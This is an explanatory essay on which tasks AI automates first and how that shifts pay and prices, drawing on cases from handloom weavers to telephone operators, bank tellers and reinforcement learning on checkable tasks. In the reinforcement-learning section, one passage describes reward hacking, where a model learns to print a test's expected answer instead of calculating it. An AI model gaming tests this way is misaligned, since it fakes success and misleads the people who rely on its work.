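# Which work AI automates first, and what that does to the value of skills

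## Tasks, skills and prices: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots take over human work piece by piece. The order affects what people earn, because one skill can become more valuable while machines make a related skill almost free. It also affects the prices of goods and services, from software and legal advice to plumbing and land. Anyone who has to forecast these changes, such as a student choosing a career or an employer deciding whom to train, needs a unit of work smaller than the job.

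In England, solicitors are lawyers who advise clients and prepare their legal documents. The British careers site Prospects lists about twenty duties for them, including taking a client's instructions, researching case law, drafting contracts, negotiating with the other side, representing clients in court, and filling in time sheets for billing. An AI system that reads and writes text can draft a contract but cannot represent a client in court, and it may or may not notice that a client is leaving something out. A single forecast of when AI will automate "solicitors" therefore has to combine different answers for different tasks.

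Each of the six is a *task*, meaning one unit of work within a job. In a review of automation forecasts, the research group Epoch AI explains that economists prefer tasks to occupations because technology has dramatically changed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers, yet both occupations still exist. Tasks are also the more useful unit for manual trades. O*NET's *Electricians*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists pulling wire through conduit and tracing faults alongside preparing cost estimates and keeping records. When O*NET asked how automated the job is, 93% of respondents answered "not at all". That may be a fair answer about the whole job, but it doesn't show that a machine could write the estimates.

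*Automation* means a machine does a task that a person used to do. The rest of the job may survive, as when software fills in a solicitor's time sheets and the solicitor still advises clients. *Augmentation* means a machine helps a person do a task that the person still controls. For example, a solicitor might ask an AI system for the other side's likely arguments before negotiating alone. Epoch AI adds *deskilling*, where technology lowers the skill a task requires, so that an assistant with the right software can draft a lease that used to need a solicitor. Many published rankings of occupations measure *exposure*, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss.

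### What machines can do, and how unevenly

In December 2026 the strongest public AI models match human experts at much of the work that needs only a computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that models are rapidly getting better at the kind of work that goes into AI research, and that their abilities there are getting harder to measure. One of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2, took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue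 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others that look similar to people, an unevenness called *jagged capability*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick's checks found no major errors in it. But the first version was dull, and the model did not detect this. After Mollick pointed it out, the model fixed the problem in minutes.

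Jaggedness only makes sense relative to people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the average human score, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores (a measure of how widely people differ):

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

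Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. Its z value was therefore 1.99, which is roughly the top 3% of expert contestants. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z value of −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16% of people. The standard deviation of a model's z values is its jaggedness index, here 1.50. A model with the same z value on every test would have an index of zero, whether it did better or worse than people.

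An average over many tasks hides these differences, which matter to a firm deciding whether to buy a model. Suppose a model gets 95% of drafting tasks right and 60% of research tasks. It will succeed on 88% of tasks at a law firm whose work is 80% drafting and 20% research, but on only 67% at a firm with the opposite mix. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, therefore recommends that AI companies report performance by task category, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

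*Verifiability*, which is how easily and reliably someone can check the result of a task, comes up in almost every attempt to predict where AI will be strong. An electrician with a meter can test in seconds whether a circuit is continuous, but nobody can say for certain whether a solicitor negotiated the best terms the other side would have accepted.

### Four meanings of "automated first"

Two people can agree about what machines can do and still disagree about which task AI automates first, because "automates first" can refer to any of four dates.

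The *ability date* is when a machine can do the task. It depends on how often the machine has to succeed and on where it does the task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So a model can reach the ability date for a task in a test well before it does in an office.

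The *cost date* is when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The machine's cost includes the fee, the time someone spends checking the output, and the damage from errors that slip through. The fee alone can decide which is cheaper. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average on one set of benchmark tests. An employee who costs $60 an hour earns that in about 27 minutes. At those rates, it would make sense to give the model a day's legal research and leave a ten-minute letter to the employee or a cheaper model.

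The *use date* is when firms start using the machine. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that the models of September 2026 could already transform large parts of the economy, and that institutions are too slow to keep up. The *loss date* is when people lose work or pay. It usually comes last, although an employer who expects a machine next year may stop hiring trainees this year.

The order of tasks can differ on all four. The table gives invented dates, in years from the start, for three tasks in an imaginary law firm.

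| Task | Ability date | Cost date | Use date | Loss date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in time sheets | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 12 |
| Drafting standard contracts | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
| Researching case law | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 5 | None |

Processing time sheets is the easiest task for a machine. But this firm keeps its records in several old computer systems, and until year 6 connecting them costs more than paying a clerk. The clerk also answers the telephone, so the firm keeps the post until the clerk retires in year 12.

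The obstacle to automating contracts is that a solicitor has to check every clause the machine writes. Checking takes less time than writing only from year 4, when the drafts become good enough. But the firm's insurer doesn't accept machine drafting until year 9. After that, the drafting hours disappear quickly, because clients need only as many contracts as they have deals.

Research is the hardest of the three for a machine, but automating it saves so many hours that it is worth paying for as soon as it works. Nobody loses work either, because clients with small disputes, who used to go without research, now order it, and the firm's researchers work as many hours as they did before, now interpreting the results.

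AI therefore automates time sheets first if we go by ability, research first if we go by cost or use, and contracts first if we go by loss. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) suggests that watching where AI improves fastest could help predict which jobs it will affect. It could, but it directly shows only the ability date. A student choosing a profession cares mostly about the loss date, and an employer planning a budget cares about the cost date.

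### The vocabulary of pay and prices

The gap between the use date and the loss date depends more on economics than on technology, so describing it requires a few terms from economics.

*Expertise* is skill that a task requires and few people have, so employers pay for it. O*NET's task list for electricians includes diagnosing a faulty system and digging trenches for conduit. Customers need both, but far more people can dig a trench than diagnose a fault.

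Two kinds of work are *substitutes* if demand for one falls when the other gets cheaper, as with a trainee's search through case law and a machine's. They are *complements* if demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. If contracts cost less to draft, for example, more deals become worth making, and each deal needs a negotiator. This is why Epoch AI expects tasks that machines cannot do to become more important as machines speed up the tasks around them.

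A complement can become a *bottleneck task*, one that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Suppose a solicitor spends ten hours on each deal, four drafting and six negotiating. A machine that drafts instantly cuts this to six hours, so the solicitor can close two-thirds more deals in the same time. Negotiation is then the bottleneck, and further improvements in drafting cannot increase the number of deals.

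A *relative price* is the price of one thing measured in units of another. If rewiring a house costs £4,000 and drafting a lease costs £1,000, the rewiring costs four leases. If AI cuts the price of the lease to £100, the rewiring costs forty leases, even though the electrician still charges £4,000. When productivity grows slowly in some services and fast elsewhere, the relative price of those services rises, which economists call the *Baumol effect*.

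Two elasticities measure how people respond to such changes. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Say the price of a will drops by 10%. If people buy 5% more wills, the elasticity is about 0.5, and total spending on wills falls by 5.5% (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). If they buy 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and spending rises by 8%. The same machine could therefore shrink the market for one legal service and expand the market for another.

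The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers or producers replace one input or good with another when relative prices change. If human document review becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine review, and firms respond by raising the ratio of machine work to human work by 3%, the elasticity is 3. For cable and the conduit that protects it, the elasticity is close to zero, because an electrician still needs the conduit when cable gets cheaper. When the elasticity is above one, an input that becomes relatively expensive takes a smaller share of total spending, because buyers move away from it faster than its price rises. When the elasticity is below one, that input's share grows. Much of the disagreement about how automation affects pay for human work is about whether this elasticity is above or below one.

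### Why jagged machines need not produce spiky pay

*Spiky skill values* are a pattern in which a few skills earn very high pay while others, just as hard to learn, lose most of theirs. For example, two legal specialisms might each take seven years to learn and each pay £80,000. If ten years later one pays £200,000 and the other £25,000, skill values have become spiky.

Spiky skill values are about pay, and the evidence for them is in wages. They are easy to confuse with jagged capability, which also describes a line with peaks and valleys but is about machines, and which researchers find by testing them. Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, argues that the order in which AI masters tasks may matter more to the economy than how far its best abilities reach. The two ideas are connected because the tasks AI masters late are an obvious place to look for valuable human skills, although being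 mastered late is not enough to make a skill valuable.

Work that AI cannot do will pay well only if it requires expertise. If a robot could wire a house but could not dig a trench through a garden full of rubble, people would still be needed to dig, but the job would pay badly because most healthy adults could learn it within days. Customers also have to keep wanting the result. If cheap AI advice leads most people to settle their disputes early, courtroom advocates will have fewer cases, even if no machine can match their skill.

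Pay can also become spiky when machines are not jagged. Suppose AI and robots became better than people at every task by the same margin, so that the jaggedness index was zero. If the law still required a licensed electrician to take responsibility for wiring, electricians could keep charging for that. People whose skill is equally demanding but not protected by such a law would have to compete with the machines on price.

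The tasks that AI does badly also change over time. Morris and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the visual puzzles too, and it scored 75%, up from 41% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That took the score from well below the human average to somewhat above it in a single generation. An electrician's apprenticeship takes three or four years, so what AI does badly could change before an apprentice finishes training.

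## What earlier waves of automation replaced first

Earlier machines also changed the value of skills within a single working life. The clearest case is cotton weaving in Britain, which went from a well-paid trade in the 1790s to a very poorly paid one by the 1830s. Automation later affected telephone operators, office workers and bank tellers, and there are better records of which of them lost out.

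### Spinning and weaving

In cotton cloth production, machines took over spinning (twisting raw cotton into yarn) before weaving (turning yarn into cloth on a loom). Better handlooms had raised the demand for yarn, which made spinning the bottleneck and gave inventors a reason to work on it. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton at more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. A machine called the spinning mule had cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780, and power-assisted mules had cut it to 300 by about 1795.

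Hand spinners lost their work, but somebody still had to weave all the cheap yarn. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes how hard it was to find enough weavers. In the best years, between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn, cost little to start and could be done at home, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners.

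The good years didn't last. The figures below come from Acemoglu and Johnson, who rely mainly on wage statistics that George Henry Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Hand weavers | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | Almost none | Up to 40 shillings |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Very few | 20 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8.25 shillings |
| 1830–1833 | 213,000 to 240,000 | At least 100,000 | 6.25 shillings |

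Acemoglu and Johnson use a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen to find that hand weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their level in the best years. A parliamentary committee reported that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820. The number of hand weavers fell later than their pay, to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

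Most of the fall in hand weavers' wages came before the power loom was common, though people usually blame the loom. By 1820 the weekly wage had dropped 59% from its 1806 level, when there were still 17 hand weavers for every power loom. *The Industrial Revolution* makes this argument about a weavers' strike in 1813, and adds that hand weaving had become so cheap that it delayed the power loom. The early fall more likely happened because the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Almost anyone could learn to weave, and the skill paid well only while few people had it.

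Acemoglu and Johnson place more emphasis on the power loom, which spread faster in the years when wages were collapsing. Its largest effect was probably to keep wages from recovering. In the first decade of the 1800s it was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast. A boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times the work of a weaver at home.

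Weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline. The cotton factory workers who ran the machines earned about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820, while successful factory owners made large profits.

The different effects of mechanising spinning and weaving misled some of the best economists of the time. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but soon stopped, because weaving offered them jobs. When machines took over weaving, spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take in so many people. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew this view two years later in a new chapter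 of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, and among young, white, American-born women the share was about 4%. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber might call any existing one. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers had about 50 million possible pairs. In a large city, a call often passed through several operators.

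Mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, replaced telephone operators on local calls first. Operators kept long-distance, information and emergency calls, which took more training and experience. AT&T, then the largest US employer, installed the switches in big cities first. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) conclude that it did so mainly because connecting calls by hand was complex in large markets, not because of the state of the labour market.

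AT&T took decades to automate its telephone exchanges, although each one changed over in a few minutes. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s. Dial service reached 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T didn't finish until 1978.

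Because cities switched in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare places where operators had just lost their work with similar places where they hadn't. They dated the switches from company records and a review of over 26,000 local newspaper pages. They used complete US census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Before the switch, employment, marriage and school enrolment among young women had followed similar trends in both groups of cities, so the later differences are more likely to have come from the machines.

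The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% right after a city switched to dial service, and it never recovered. Many operators left within a year or two, so many young women would have held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch to dial may have closed off this first job to as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages.

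The women who were already operators did worse. Many changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 of them over ten years. They compared these women with working neighbours of about the same age and family situation. Operators in cities that switched were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

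Young women could find other work partly because offices were hiring. About 20% of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. Replacement jobs were scarcer in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those the Great Depression had hit hard. An official who expects the same adjustment today would need to know which occupation will add jobs. It may not be clerical work, because AI is good at much of it.

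### Computers and middle-paid jobs

Until recently a computer could do only what a programmer had spelled out step by step. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this limit to explain which jobs computers change. Economists now call their explanation the *routine-task hypothesis*. A task is routine if someone can write down complete rules for it, such as adding up invoices or sorting parts by size. Computers replace people at routine tasks, both clerical and manual. They make people more productive at non-routine thinking, such as diagnosing a patient or managing staff, because that work uses records and calculations that computers make easier to obtain. They have little direct effect on non-routine physical work, such as cleaning an office.

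Autor, Levy and Murnane tested this with official US descriptions of occupations. From 1970 onwards, the industries that adopted computers fastest also moved fastest from routine to non-routine work. These shifts could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

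The rule worked because people cannot explain much of what they do well. Most of us can recognise a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face precisely enough for a stranger to find them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and Autor later named this *Polanyi's paradox*. It kept computers from replacing both senior managers and cleaners, since neither could write out the rules of their jobs.

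Much of the routine work was in middle-paid jobs, such as bookkeeping and factory assembly. As computers spread, employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale relative to the middle, which economists call *job polarisation*. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses production, transport and construction jobs as the middle group. Relative to that group, low-skill service jobs grew 2.5% a year from 1980 to 2020, and managerial, professional and technical jobs grew 2.1% a year. The paper estimates that technology accounts for about two-thirds of each gap. It also finds a weaker version of the pattern between 1910 and 1960, so computers strengthened an existing trend.

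Employment and pay did not always move together. Computers reduced the number of accounting clerks but raised the pay of those who stayed. Growth at the top of the pay scale didn't protect everyone there either. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues report that earnings fell among people already in jobs that new technology changed, mainly older, white-collar and higher-paid workers. The economist William Kerr cites similar evidence from Sweden in a comment published with the paper by Liu and colleagues. Swedish workers who started out in occupations that later declined earned about 5% less from 1986 to 2013 than comparable workers in other occupations. The loss was about 10% for the lowest-paid workers in the declining occupations.

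Machine learning has removed much of the limit that Polanyi described, because a system can now learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Experts at the board game Go cannot fully explain how they choose their moves, but in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Autor, Levy and Murnane had listed legal writing among the non-routine tasks where computers would help people, and AI systems now draft contracts themselves. So even if nobody could write a manual for a job, that no longer shows the job is safe from automation.

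### Cash machines and bank tellers

Autor, Levy and Murnane gave the bank teller as an example of routine work, but cash machines did not quickly eliminate the job. The economist James Bessen made tellers a popular example in arguments against fears of automation. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch in the United States fell from about 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, so the total number of tellers in those branches fell by only about 7% (13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other products.

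US lawmakers were also relaxing old limits on where banks could open branches, so part of this growth had little to do with cash machines. This account also leaves out the later decline in teller jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, a fall of more than a third.

Customers could now bank online or on a phone. The cash machine had replaced one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, but the banking app gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Even tellers who were good at selling loans, whose jobs had been safe from the cash machine, were now at risk.

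A list of a worker's tasks would not have revealed that danger. Kerr similarly argues that solar panels and batteries threaten coal miners' jobs more than better mining machines do.

### Two centuries of inventions

Single cases can mislead, so it helps to have a study that treats many occupations in the same way. Liu and colleagues matched inventions to work by comparing texts. They had a language model summarise US patents going back to 1836, and had another list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 tasks per occupation. They then converted each summary and each task into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which represents its meaning. The similarity of a patent *p* and a task *j* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

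similarity = (p · j) ÷ (|p| × |j|)

Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so their similarity score is close to 1. Liu and colleagues count a task as exposed to a patent if the pair scores above the 95th percentile for that period. For example, patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators. A task's exposure in a given decade is the share of that decade's patents that match it.

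Each occupation then has two measures, the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. Suppose two jobs have four tasks each. In the first job, each task matches 5% of new patents. In the second, one task matches 20% and the other three match none. Average exposure is 5% in both, but people in the second job can move their time to the three tasks that no machine does.

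This difference shows up in employment. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade. If its exposure was also one standard deviation more concentrated, that gap was 6 to 7 points smaller. This fits both the tellers of the 1990s, who lost one task, and the hand weavers, whose job was mostly the task the power loom took over.

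A patent can match a worker's task without the machine replacing the worker. A patent for a calculating machine matches an accountant's task of preparing financial statements, but the machine may just make the accountant faster. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to employment after each kind of match. For manual tasks, exposure was followed by job losses throughout the period after 1910. For cognitive tasks, exposure went with rising employment between 1910 and 1970, but with falling employment between 1960 and 2020. Machines thus began to replace cognitive work on balance sometime in the 1960s, long before modern AI.

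Earlier waves of automation rarely involved tasks that require dealing with people. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* puts these tasks' share of the matches at close to zero in the nineteenth century and about 5% in 2010. Liu and colleagues found no clear link between employment and the exposure of these tasks.

The early results are less reliable than the later ones. The first official US dictionary of occupations dates from 1939, so the task lists for earlier decades depend on what a language model could find or guess. Kerr warns that the model may have attributed today's tasks to past jobs. The effects are also weak between 1880 and 1920, when census definitions of occupations kept changing.

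Liu and colleagues then used their model to project the effect of AI over ten years. They assumed that AI can fully do cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn and can half do those that take one to five years. They also assumed that its price will fall by 14% a year, as computer prices did from 1984 to 2015. They ran the model again with a separate, published measure of which tasks generative AI can do. The table shows the yearly change in demand for three groups of workers relative to middle-paid manual jobs.

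| Group | Main projection | With the other measure of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales workers and professionals | −0.29% | −0.82% |
| Clerks and technicians | −0.85% | −1.12% |

Over ten years, the main projection adds up to a relative fall of about 6% for managers, 3% for sales workers and professionals, and 8% for clerks and technicians. These changes are small, but they reverse the trend from 1910 to 2020, when technology raised demand for the most educated occupations by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) explains that the projection is about shares of employment, so it doesn't mean there will be more manual jobs in total.

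The assumptions now look too cautious for office work. AI systems already do some work that takes people much longer than five years to learn, such as producing the computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model also leaves out new tasks that AI might create, which could push demand the other way. It assumes that AI will automate only thinking work, but Kerr objects that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and that if they succeed, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most threatened. The direction of the projection is therefore more useful to a student than its size, though even the direction depends on robots still lagging behind AI.

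### Which patterns repeated

People already in a job generally lost more than people who had yet to choose one. In Liu and colleagues' study, one standard deviation more exposure reduced employment in an occupation over ten years by about 11% among workers who were 46 to 65 at the start, and by about 7% among those aged 26 to 45. Among those under 26, the fall was about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. A forecast that an occupation will shrink therefore has different implications for a school leaver than for someone who has spent twenty years in it.

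Machines also usually took decades to spread. This gave people some warning, but not a reliable idea of when their pay would fall. Handloom weavers lost most of their income while power looms were still rare, and telephone operators in a given city lost their work almost overnight, decades after automatic switching was invented.

Skill did not reliably protect workers from automation. When a machine for making window glass replaced glassblowing in the early twentieth century, the wages of blowers and their assistants fell by 40% and several skilled trades disappeared. High demand for a skill did not guarantee that the demand would last, either. Cheap yarn made weavers scarce and well paid, which attracted new weavers and inventors trying to mechanize weaving.

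Other patterns changed from one wave to the next. Machines mostly replaced manual work until computers began to replace clerical work as well. Displaced spinners and would-be telephone operators found other jobs nearby, but hand weavers mostly did not. Technology favoured educated workers for a century, but AI may now do the opposite.

Work with people had low exposure to automation for the longest time, and Bryan Seegmiller, an economist behind the two-century study, told Kellogg Insight that this pattern will generally continue. But the historical evidence for his prediction is weaker than it looks, because hardly any inventions in those two centuries could hold a conversation.

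## Judging whether a machine can learn a task

Machines that could not hold a conversation are a poor guide to which tasks AI will learn next, so a forecaster needs a test that applies to the task itself. Such a test can estimate when a machine will be able to do the task, but not when anyone will use it.

The simplest method is to look at what AI does now and assume that it will get better at similar things. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two failures of this method within about ten years. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well wherever a programmer could specify the problem. Machine learning then largely removed that limit. Economists next described AI as a machine for making predictions, because that was what the systems of the mid-2010s did best. Soon afterwards, AI began writing essays and code. A 2016 table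 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and could not do, doesn't mention programming or mathematics.

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks it cannot do at all, a forecaster needs some idea of what makes them hard. One way to judge this is by how long evolution has shaped the skill, and another is by how much data and feedback a machine can learn from.

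### How old the skill is

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that in perception and movement it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old". Moravec attributed this contrast, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution, which had improved seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but had worked on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000 years. Seeing and moving feel effortless because the brain is so good at them.

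Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, developed this into a way to forecast automation. The argument starts with how little the genome can store. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold less than one gigabyte, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the space needed. Evolution therefore cannot have set the connections one by one. It can only have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

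Erdil then estimates how much computation this learning takes. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A person reaches the age of 30 after roughly a billion (10⁹) seconds:

lifetime training = (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

The leading AI systems of 2024 had already used at least that much computation and had learned from far more data than any person. If they had also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would have been better than people at everything. They weren't, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. Those should be old tasks that mattered for survival, because natural selection had the time and the pressure to improve the brain's methods for them. Seeing and moving are tasks of this kind. Reading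 isn't, and a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds.

The last step explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. Strong selection for an ability leaves little variation in it, so nearly everyone can pick up a cup, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform everyone else, so mathematics looks hard and picking up a cup looks easy. Erdil proposes the rule that, for the same amount of training, AI should learn a task sooner when the gap between the median person and the best is bigger, but treats this as one signal among several.

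In December 2024 this reasoning led Erdil to expect early automation, in no particular order, of:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art, where the artist doesn't have to be human
- much of the remote work of senior managers, although Erdil expected AI mostly to make managers more productive and not to take their posts.

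Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later, because their work requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also usually work in person, but they don't belong in this group because their jobs don't depend on complex movements.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's argument to the whole US labour market. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unspoken know-how the task needs, and whether the brain has better methods than AI. Management, science and technology jobs were rated most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs least. The ratings show what the argument implies for each job, but they are a weak test of it because they came from AI models and not from observed automation. One of the models rated nearly every job with "technician" in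 its title as highly exposed, regardless of the work involved.

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested the paradox and that it rests on a biased choice of tasks. If 100 tasks were split evenly into those easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines, knowing how hard people find a task would tell you nothing about how hard it is for a machine. But AI researchers rarely discuss the first two groups. Measuring the brightness of an image is too easy to be interesting, and predicting stock prices is so hard that there is little progress to report. In the remaining 50 tasks, everything people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa, so the paradox appears to hold universally.

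This is a good objection to Moravec's paradox as a general law. It matters less to someone choosing a career, because machines already do many of the tasks that are easy for both people and machines. But some tasks that are hard for both, such as picking investments, are paid work, and the paradox would wrongly put them among the first to be automated.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that machines can learn without the older ones. Lawyers and scientists use common sense when they reason, and believers in the paradox usually consider common sense hard for machines. In early 2026, Narayanan still thought AI was a long way from replacing expert reasoning in law or scientific research.

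Results since then support Erdil's view on mathematics and programming. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level, according to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, and AI has since progressed to research mathematics. But Narayanan was right that the paradox gives false comfort about physical work. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Driverless cars, which also depend on perception, are now on public roads.

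### Data and feedback

Mathematics and programming are recent skills in evolutionary terms, but they also have another advantage: a computer can check the results. This matters because of how companies now train AI. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which gives it some ability at almost anything people write about. *Reinforcement learning* then improves the model through practice. For software bugs, a simple version works like this:

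1. Developers collect programs with known bugs, along with tests that a correct program would pass.
2. The model writes several different fixes for one bug, say sixteen.
3. Software runs the tests on each fix and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program subtracts the average reward for that bug. If four of the sixteen fixes pass, the average is 0.25, so those four score +0.75 and the other twelve score −0.25.
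5. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
6. The cycle starts again with another bug, and may repeat millions of times.

If all sixteen fixes fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. So practice helps only once the model sometimes succeeds, which is why the earlier training on text is important. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems as the major new stage that companies added to training in 2025. Models that practised on mathematics and coding puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps.

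The feedback has to be cheap and quick because the model needs a lot of it. A test that runs in one second can produce 86,400 results a day on one computer, and a company can use thousands of computers at once. A senior lawyer who takes an hour to mark a legal argument can mark about eight a day. The feedback also has to be reliable, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If the tests use only one input, a program that prints the expected answer without calculating it will pass, and training will make the model write more programs like it.

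Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking an answer takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the answer's quality, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task of this kind within a few years.

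According to Karpathy's *Verifiability*, forecasters in the 1980s judged whether a task could be automated by asking whether programmers could specify it. For AI, the test is whether developers can verify the results. Karpathy adds that the AI must be able to restart the task and make many attempts.

The evidence for Wei's law has a weakness much like the one Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But Wei notes that a benchmark without an easy check would have trouble becoming popular. A list of solved benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how well AI does on work that is hard to check.

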